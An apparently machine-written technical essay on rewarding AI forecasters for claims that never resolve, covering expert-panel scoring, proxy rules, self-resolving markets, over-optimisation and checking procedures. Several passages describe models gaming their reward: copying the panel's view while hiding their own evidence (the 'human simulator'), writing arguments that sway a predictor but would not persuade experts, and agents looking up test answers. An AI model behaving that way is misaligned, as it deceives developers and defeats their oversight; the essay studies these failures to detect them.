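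Gao and colleagues (2016) propose giving up peer prediction when some trusted answers are available. Their simpler scheme checks a random share of reports against trusted ones and gives a fixed reward for the rest. They prove that, under natural conditions, it never needs more checks than the known peer-prediction methods need to make honesty the highest-reward equilibrium. Participants' incentives in the simpler scheme depend only on the checks, whereas under peer prediction the checks must also outweigh what a group gains by coordinating on something irrelevant. In peer grading, teaching assistants who have read the essays provide the trusted reports. For a claim that never resolves, the closest substitute is an expert's opinion, which may also be wrong.

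## Rewarding a model for matching predicted expert opinion

A developer can also use the judgement of people who know the subject in place of the missing outcome, and compare a model's credences with it. Researchers have designed several such scores for human forecasters. All of them try to avoid a weakness of the simplest design, which rewards two people for giving the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* illustrates this weakness with a game in which two players label a picture and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type only "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species, so the organiser never learns which species she recognised.

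### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues try to solve this by carefully choosing whose answers people have to predict. They recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two teams that have no contact, and pay each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on when they want to match each other but can't talk. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural answer to settle on is the most accurate one.

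Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also settle on answers that took little thought. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all name the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by changing hers. But if they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and they all expect such modelling to produce the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

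To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that the forecasts closest to the outcomes would win $100, and another that the forecasts closest to those of an expert panel would win. The panel was 17 superforecasters with outstanding records in an earlier IARPA tournament. A third group could win only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The first column covers people's central forecasts, and the second covers the full range of values they considered plausible.

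| Group | Central forecast | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcomes. On the full range, it worked slightly but significantly worse, though still better than the lottery. This is good evidence that an expert panel can replace outcomes as an incentive for people. But the researchers scored the panel's superforecasters on outcomes, so the panel had its own reason to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that the experiment therefore didn't test two teams that only predict each other.

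The individual forecasts also suggest that people found it hard to predict how the panel's view would differ from their own. For daily COVID-19 deaths in India, the median forecast was 2,464 among people rewarded for matching the panel and 2,406 among people rewarded for matching the outcome. The panel's median was 1,565. People who can't predict how experts will differ from them may report their own beliefs. A model trained on thousands of expert forecasts could probably predict the difference much better, and the reward would then favor reporting the experts' number.

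In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths, with and without each of 13 policies. The forecasters expected a federal mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths in 2020. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But teams can agree and still share a large error. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020, with no change in policy, was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later analyses found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict.

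After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven put the average difference at 15%.

### Proxy scoring rules

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues replace the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate made from other people's forecasts. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecaster's stated probability and this estimate. They prove that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly exactly when the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. For example, an unbiased estimate for claims with a true probability of 70% could be 60% half the time and 80% the other half.

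A crowd's average forecast is often too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues explain why with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely at first. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads. Each should give heads a 68% chance on the next toss, so their average is also 68%. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%. To correct for this, Witkowski and colleagues push the average forecast, m, away from 50%:

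estimate = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

An exponent of 2 turns an average forecast of 70% into about 84%. That exponent had worked best in earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, so the choice of exponent relied on known outcomes, although the score itself doesn't use them.

They tested how well the score identified the better of two forecasters, using 98 questions from the same tournament. With 30 questions, it was right an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for a Brier score that used the outcomes. With four questions or fewer, it did slightly better than the Brier score, presumably because single outcomes are noisy. These results support using crowd opinion for measurement, and *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) uses such scores to decide whose forecasts should get more weight.

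The forecasters in this test weren't trying to match the crowd, so it provides little evidence about how the score works as an incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a more relevant experiment, in which people forecast low-probability events. Proxy scoring made their forecasts more accurate than no incentive did, and about as accurate as ordinary Brier scoring did.

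### Self-resolving prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money when the outcome proves them right. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's own last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs. If a forecaster moves the market from p to q and the last forecast is r, her score is:

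r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Someone who repeats the previous forecast scores zero, so the market doesn't reward people for all giving the same answer. With natural logarithms, someone who moves the forecast from 20% to 60% scores 0.38 if the last forecast is also 60%. She would score 1.15 if she reported 90% instead and the last forecast was also 90%, so she has a reason to exaggerate if later forecasters will believe her.

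Hiding a forecaster's report from the person she is scored against creates a different problem, because her best report can then differ from her own credence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each receives independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The first forecaster's evidence favours the claim, so her credence is 80%. She sees a 68% chance that the second will report 80% and a 32% chance that the second will report 20%, so her best report is the average, about 61%. Her best report would be 74% if the second forecaster had five such pieces of evidence, and 80% if the second had unlimited evidence.

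Srinivasan and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence removes both temptations. If enough people forecast after a participant, her influence on the last forecast becomes negligible, and honesty is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same prior and that, given the truth, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. Models trained on the same texts would violate the second assumption, and a misconception they shared could survive to the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on people and call such tests the most important next step.

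### How the reward discards what the panel doesn't know

In all three designs, honesty gives a forecaster the best expected score only if her best guess about the claim is also her best guess about the judgement used to score her. This condition can fail when a model knows something that the panel doesn't.

Let y be the model's report and C the panel's credence, which the model has to predict. If the penalty is the squared distance between them, its expected value is:

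E[(y − C)²] = (y − E[C])² + Var(C)

The model's report doesn't affect the second term, so the model does best by making the first term zero, which means reporting E[C], the credence it expects from the panel. This is consensus mimicry, because the formula doesn't include the model's own probability for the claim.

Suppose the panel's forecast is 20% and the model has evidence that justifies 60%. The model's penalty is 0.16 if it reports 60% and zero if it reports 20%. Its evidence can improve its score only by helping it predict the panel's forecast. If it assigned a 10% probability to the experts having found the same evidence and moved to 60%, its best report would be 24%.

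Himmelstein (2021) describes an alternative score that averages the Brier scores a forecast would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. This score differs from the squared distance only by an amount that depends only on the crowd's probabilities, so the best report is still the crowd's forecast, even though the score looks more like a measure of accuracy.

Mixing in some real outcomes helps less than one might hope. If outcomes have weight w and the panel has the rest, the best report is:

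w × 60% + (1 − w) × 20%

With a weight of 10% on outcomes, the best report rises only to 24%. With 50% it is 40%, and even with 90% it is 56%. These figures assume that this claim will resolve. If it never does, w is zero, and the best report stays at 20% however many other claims the developer can check. Anchoring on other claims has the same limitation in coherence training.

Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help less when a model's evidence comes from a long calculation or from combining thousands of documents. The chance that any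 expert has done the same may be close to zero, and adding experts then makes little difference.

### The choice of panel

Because the model learns to report the panel's view, the developer partly decides the answers when she chooses the panel. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, a method Karger and colleagues had recommended for forecasts about threats to humanity. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. A model rewarded for matching the experts would therefore report a risk about eight times as high as one rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

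*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements that narrowed very little over the course of the tournament, despite discussion. Track records don't show which group to choose either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The tournament did not test reciprocal scoring in isolation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could also earn money for persuasive arguments and for forecasts of intermediate events, such as a small pandemic. So nobody can tell how much the long-run forecasts reflect participants' own beliefs and how much they reflect guesses about what others believe.

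### Showing the panel the model's evidence

A developer could show the experts the model's evidence before they judge the claim. If the evidence raises their estimate from 20% to 60%, the model will score best by reporting 60%, so its report will reflect the evidence.

However, the reward gives the model no reason to share the evidence, because a model that withholds it and reports 20% also has a penalty of zero. Withholding it is also safer if the experts' reaction is uncertain. If they are equally likely to move to 50% or 70%, a model that shares the evidence and reports 60% has a penalty of 0.01. The developer could instead reward the model for changing the panel's mind, as the self-resolving market does, but then a persuasive falsehood could be rewarded as much as good evidence.

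Experts may also respond to the model's number without checking its evidence. Suppose they start at 20%, the model reports 60%, and they move part of the way towards it:

| How far the panel moves | Panel's new credence | Model's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 0.16 |
| Half of the way | 40% | 0.04 |
| Nine tenths of the way | 56% | 0.0016 |
| All the way | 60% | 0 |

As long as the experts keep any of their original view, the model still scores best by reporting 20%, but the penalty for reporting something else shrinks as they defer more. If they defer completely, every report gets the maximum score, whether it is 60%, 5% or 99%. The developer would then see perfect agreement between the model and the experts, but she could learn nothing about the model from the score.

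A developer can keep the model from influencing its own target by recording the experts' credences before training and never updating them. But the recorded credences become outdated, and the reward discourages the model from using anything discovered since. If the developer consults the experts again, they may have read the model's earlier answers. A model that copied their 20% estimate would seem to confirm it, and they might become more confident without any new evidence.

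For most claims, no expert panel will have given an opinion. The developer would have to train a second model to predict what experts would say, and use its predictions as the target. The first model would learn to copy the predictor's mistakes along with the experts'. If the predictor outputs 30% where real experts would say 20%, the model scores best by reporting 30%. If the predictor also takes the model's arguments as input, the model could learn to write arguments that shift the predictor's output but wouldn't persuade an expert.

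### The human simulator

Consensus mimicry is closely related to a problem in Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and train the system to answer questions about what is happening there. This training could produce a system that reports what it knows, or a "human simulator" that predicts what a person looking at the camera images would believe and gives that as its answer.

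If people judge every training example correctly, the two systems give the same answers and receive the same reward. Their answers differ when a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The first system then reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Scoring a model against a panel makes this worse, because the training also includes examples where the experts are wrong. On those examples, the simulator scores better than the honest model. In the earlier case, the simulator gets no penalty for reporting 20%, while the honest model gets a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 60%. More careful training would make the simulator better at predicting the experts, but wouldn't make it report its own best estimate.

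A developer would also find it hard to spot the simulator from its credences, because it doesn't have to give 50% to everything or become certain of arbitrary claims. If the experts are well calibrated and informative, a model that copies them perfectly is too. But the developer loses the model's own knowledge, which is most valuable where it goes beyond the experts'.

### How good copying can be

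If the experts know more than the model, copying them is an improvement. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a sense of how much. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters can see the platform's probability as of ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score for submitting that number, which the benchmark treats as a market price. Scores are calculated as 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

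As of August 2026, copying the displayed price scored 70.93, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 4.67 points higher than copying, and Cassi, the best-known AI entry, scored 5.67 points higher than copying.

Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was demonstrably more accurate, after correcting for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price forecasters had seen, so it makes beating the market look somewhat harder than beating a copier.

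The benchmark's organisers also ran their own models on the same questions with and without the displayed price. The median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models would have scored higher still by copying the price exactly.

Copying the panel helps when the panel is more accurate than the model. Suppose the model's credences are typically 20 percentage points away from the true probabilities and the panel's are 10 points away, with independent errors. Copying the panel lowers the part of the Brier score due to these errors from 0.04 to 0.01. A weighted average, with 80% on the panel and 20% on the model, would lower it to 0.008. If the two error sizes are swapped, copying raises it from 0.01 to 0.04.

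Rewarding a model for matching a panel is therefore most useful while the model is weak, and does more harm as the model improves. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI models were likely as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best models may no longer have much to learn from a panel of superforecasters on questions like ForecastBench's.

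The market prices also came from people who find out whether their forecasts were right and who, if they trade for money, lose it when they are wrong. A panel gets no such correction for its views on the next century's pandemics or on what a Victorian liberal believed. A developer also couldn't calculate how accurate the model would be if it copied the panel, so she would have to judge from other evidence whether the panel's members know more than the model.

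The gain on ForecastBench came from including the price in the models' prompts, and the models could depart from it. They weren't rewarded for matching it. A developer can use expert opinion in the same way, by showing the model what the panel thinks without penalising it for disagreeing.

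## Training on questions that resolve and keeping the proxies for checking

All of these proxies can lose their value once a developer puts them in the reward. She could instead train the model with a proper scoring rule on questions that resolve, and use the proxies only to check its answers to questions that don't. Answers to those questions would then not affect the reward, so training would not directly favour uninformative, coordinated or copied ones. This approach works only if what the model learns from questions that resolve carries over to those that don't.

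### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing, so the model has no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty on the confidence that the model states with its answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, and that reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

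Both terms matter. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would bring this problem back even with the first term in place, because the certainly wrong answer would earn more than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. On new questions of this kind, the model's expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%).

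### A forecaster that became more consistent without a reward for it

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* applies a similar reward to forecasting. A language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, most of them asking for a person or a place. Filtering left 52,183 questions. Over 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the filtered set and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

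With Damani and colleagues' reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so the model gained little by guessing instead of answering "Unknown", which earns zero. The researchers added a second point for a right answer, which raises the 0.01 to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly.

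They tested the resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that the training set didn't use. It had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It also answered correctly more often than Qwen3-235B, but less often than some other large models.

The researchers never rewarded consistency, but they measured it before and after training on the benchmark of Paleka and colleagues, whose questions resolve by 2028. The table gives the average guaranteed profit on each of the ten checks, where lower is better:

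| Check | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| All ten together | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

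Results improved on nine of the ten consistency checks, which used questions that reach years beyond the training data. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to be more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve. Training for accuracy therefore seems a better way to improve consistency than making forecasts consistent is to improve accuracy.

The gain is modest, though. The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% on guaranteed profit and 19% on the noise-adjusted score, but its detailed results show only 15% and 4%. The largest percentage improvements came from checks that had few violations to begin with. The two checks on conditional probabilities, which had tracked accuracy best across forecasters, improved by 15% and 3%. Results on the negation check got worse, as they did when Dragonevskiy trained a model on facts alone. Because nobody had trained on the negation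 check, its result can be used as a warning that some of the model's credences must be wrong.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose supplementing outcome-based rewards with rewards for consistent reasoning and for predictions on related questions, such as whether a presidential candidate will lead the polls in October. They worry that a forecaster can otherwise earn a high reward on a yes-or-no question by moving towards 0% or 100% without any sound reasoning. Many of the related questions resolve, so outcomes would still determine much of the reward. But the developer would give up an independent check. If she had rewarded low guaranteed profit here, she could no longer have learned much from a better negation score.

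Lee and colleagues also discuss questions without clear resolution criteria, such as whether ChatGPT has had a positive impact on English teaching. They suggest training the model's earlier forecast towards its later one, made after more evidence has arrived. This could help if the later forecast is better informed. For a claim about a Victorian liberal, years may pass without any new evidence, and the reward then measures only whether the model's two forecasts agree.

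### Whether calibration carries over

The improvement in calibration carries over only partly to unfamiliar topics. Damani and colleagues trained a model on one kind of question, then tested it on six others, including school mathematics and obscure facts. Its average calibration error on those six tests was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 after ordinary training, but this was still seven times its error on the familiar questions.

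An outcome-free proxy detected part of this problem. When the model gave several rival answers to one question, only one of which could be right, its confidences added up to about 100% on the familiar questions but often to more on unfamiliar ones, so a developer could have noticed the overconfidence without an answer key. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, later trained models to list several answers at once, with a formatting rule that keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 100% when only one answer is right. The rule makes the output coherent, but the sum within a list can no longer reveal overconfidence.

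Other studies suggest that the similarity of the tasks matters:

- *CALIBER* (2026) reports that calibration gains from mathematics training carried over to science and trivia questions, but treats SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, as a more extreme change.
- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to read confidence from a model's internal states and found no stable benefit when moving between factual recall, logic and mathematics.
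- In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a standard method's calibration collapsed when a model trained to use tools had to answer chemistry questions. The proposed remedy cut the error by 40%, which still left it at 0.358.
- *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) had more success with varied training data. A calibrator trained on seven data sets reached an error of 0.118 on an unfamiliar test of AI agents, better than calibrators trained on that test directly.

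Training on one question format may also do little for forecasts in another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compared training on short-answer questions with training on yes-or-no questions, using 20,000 of each. The average reward on short-answer forecasts, under Damani and colleagues' formula, rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after short-answer training but only to 0.004 after yes-or-no training. Training on short answers alone didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Claims that never resolve often come in a third format, such as "X would have happened if Y had", which neither training set covers.

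There is less evidence about whether training carries over across time. OpenForecaster-8B's accuracy declined gradually from May to August 2025, as the test questions moved further from its training data. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecaster on questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast, and a hundred-year horizon is about 400 times as long as the longest of these. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), notes that nobody has yet tested whether a forecaster trained on news questions does well in expert tournaments or with real money.

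More testing would narrow these gaps but could not close the last one. Suppose two models give identical credences on every claim anyone can ever check, but one gives a 2% chance to a certain counterfactual about 2020 and the other gives 60%. Any test that uses outcomes must give them the same score, because they differ only on claims that no one can check. Coherence tests will rarely rule out either model, because the logical links between such claims and checkable ones are weak. A developer can measure how fast calibration deteriorates as questions become less like the training set, and then argue that the unresolvable claims lie within a certain distance of that set, but this argument depends on judgement about which differences between questions matter.

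### Choosing by a proxy is also optimisation

Keeping a proxy out of the reward doesn't protect it if the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model. A small calculation shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose a version's consistency score is the sum of its skill and some luck, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. Suppose also that one version in a hundred has collapsed into something like the coin-flip forecaster, which has a perfect consistency score but a skill four units below average. The developer keeps whichever version scores highest:

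| Versions compared | Winner's average skill if none has collapsed | Chance that the winner has collapsed | Winner's average skill overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 5% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 18% | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 39% | −0.62 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −1.89 |

Choosing from more versions always helps if none of them has collapsed, although half of the winner's lead is luck. If the pool includes rare collapsed versions, the benefit peaks at about eight versions, and by fifty the developer would have done better to pick one at random. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them, because a wide enough search will find a collapsed version.

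A developer can reach fifty tries without noticing. Three training settings, four prompts and ten saved checkpoints make 120 combinations, though they amount to fewer independent tries because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike. Developers also select when they drop training questions that seem to make the model inconsistent, or choose a prompt by its consistency score.

Experiments had already found this rise and fall in ordinary language-model training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers for the small models' scores. The large model's score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and when they simply picked the best of n answers. For best-of-n, the true score followed:

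true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Picking from 20 answers gives a divergence of about 2, and picking from 60,000 gives about 10. Penalizing movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better result for a given divergence.

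In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall but loses 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The rule needs an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true goal, and nobody can measure that difference for claims that never resolve.

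Later work has extended the picture in three ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

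M is the number of human-style comparisons behind the proxy, and K is the permitted divergence. When data limits improvement, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The theory also includes a factor for how informative comparisons on some questions are about others. If that factor is zero, the upper bound on improvement is also zero, however hard the developer optimises.

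The third finding is that recalibrating a proxy on real results can keep it closer to the real reward. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used a learned predictor of experimental results as a reward. With a fixed predictor, the gap between predicted and real reward reached about 2.0 by step 96. When the researchers repeatedly recalibrated the predictor on real experiments, the gap stayed below 1 and fell to 0.17 by step 128. This strongly supports refreshing a proxy with outcomes wherever they exist, but the method can't be used on questions without outcomes.

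### A checking procedure

A developer who trains on outcomes can still learn a good deal about the model's other credences if she plans the checks before training.

She should hold back whole types of consistency check, because a rule such as "answer every negation with 100% minus the first answer" also works on new questions of the same type. She might look at negation and paraphrase checks during development and save the conditional checks for the end. She should also report each type separately, since OpenForecaster-8B improved overall while its negation score got worse. Unseen checks will still miss any error that produces no contradiction, such as the coin-flip forecaster's.

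To catch that forecaster, she can mix in claims whose truth she knows, without marking them. For example, a newly catalogued letter might settle a claim about a Victorian politician. The known claims should look like the unresolvable ones around them, with no resolution date or named source of truth to give them away. Simulations can supply more. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds of peer review, credit risk and covert messages in which they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome from the information shown. The developer can then compare a credence with the right probability instead of a single outcome. Exact probabilities also help to expose cheating. Some agents looked up the test answers and got perfect scores, which no honest forecaster could have achieved from the information given.

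Small samples limit this check. Among 100 known claims given a well-calibrated 70%, the share that turn out true will typically vary by about five percentage points, so the developer could easily overlook a real error of that size. A more serious problem is that the check misses any behaviour that depends on a difference between the known claims and the rest. One difference always remains, because somebody could find out whether the known claims are true.

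She should report a measure of informativeness on the known claims beside every consistency or calibration score. Afifi and colleagues show why. Training cut their forecaster's calibration error by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 beat that of every other model they tested. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Better forecasts were possible, since the market's prices scored 0.189.

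One property can improve while the other gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one method cut calibration error on unfamiliar tests from 46.9% to 25.5%, but the chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 65.7% to 61.2%. Random confidence scores would give 50%. On claims with no known answer, the developer can measure confidence but can't measure informativeness.

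The models that write the checks and grade the answers should come from a different family than the model under test. Qwen3-4B graded OpenForecaster-8B's answers in training and Llama-4-Scout graded them in the final evaluation, and the two graders agreed on about 97% of answers. A second grader can expose answers that exploit a quirk of the first, but it will miss errors that both graders make.

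Reading the model's explanations can't replace these checks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed news articles from the prompts of a model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast substantially, the written reasoning didn't change. Small classifiers that took the model's internal states as input gave better-calibrated confidence than the model stated. But the researchers trained those classifiers on questions with answers, so their calibration, too, may not carry over to other questions.

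The developer also needs a rule for what to do when a model fails a check. If she retrains until every check passes, she is selecting for models that pass the checks, as in the table of fifty versions. She could instead look for the cause on questions that resolve, correct it there using outcomes, and test the new model with checks she has not used before. If she has no unused checks left, it is safer to withhold the model's credences on that kind of claim.

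A model could still pass all of these checks by giving accurate credences when an answer exists and coherently repeating educated opinion when one doesn't. The developer's best chance of detecting this is to include claims where educated opinion turned out to be wrong and the training data doesn't yet contain the correction, but such claims are hard to collect.
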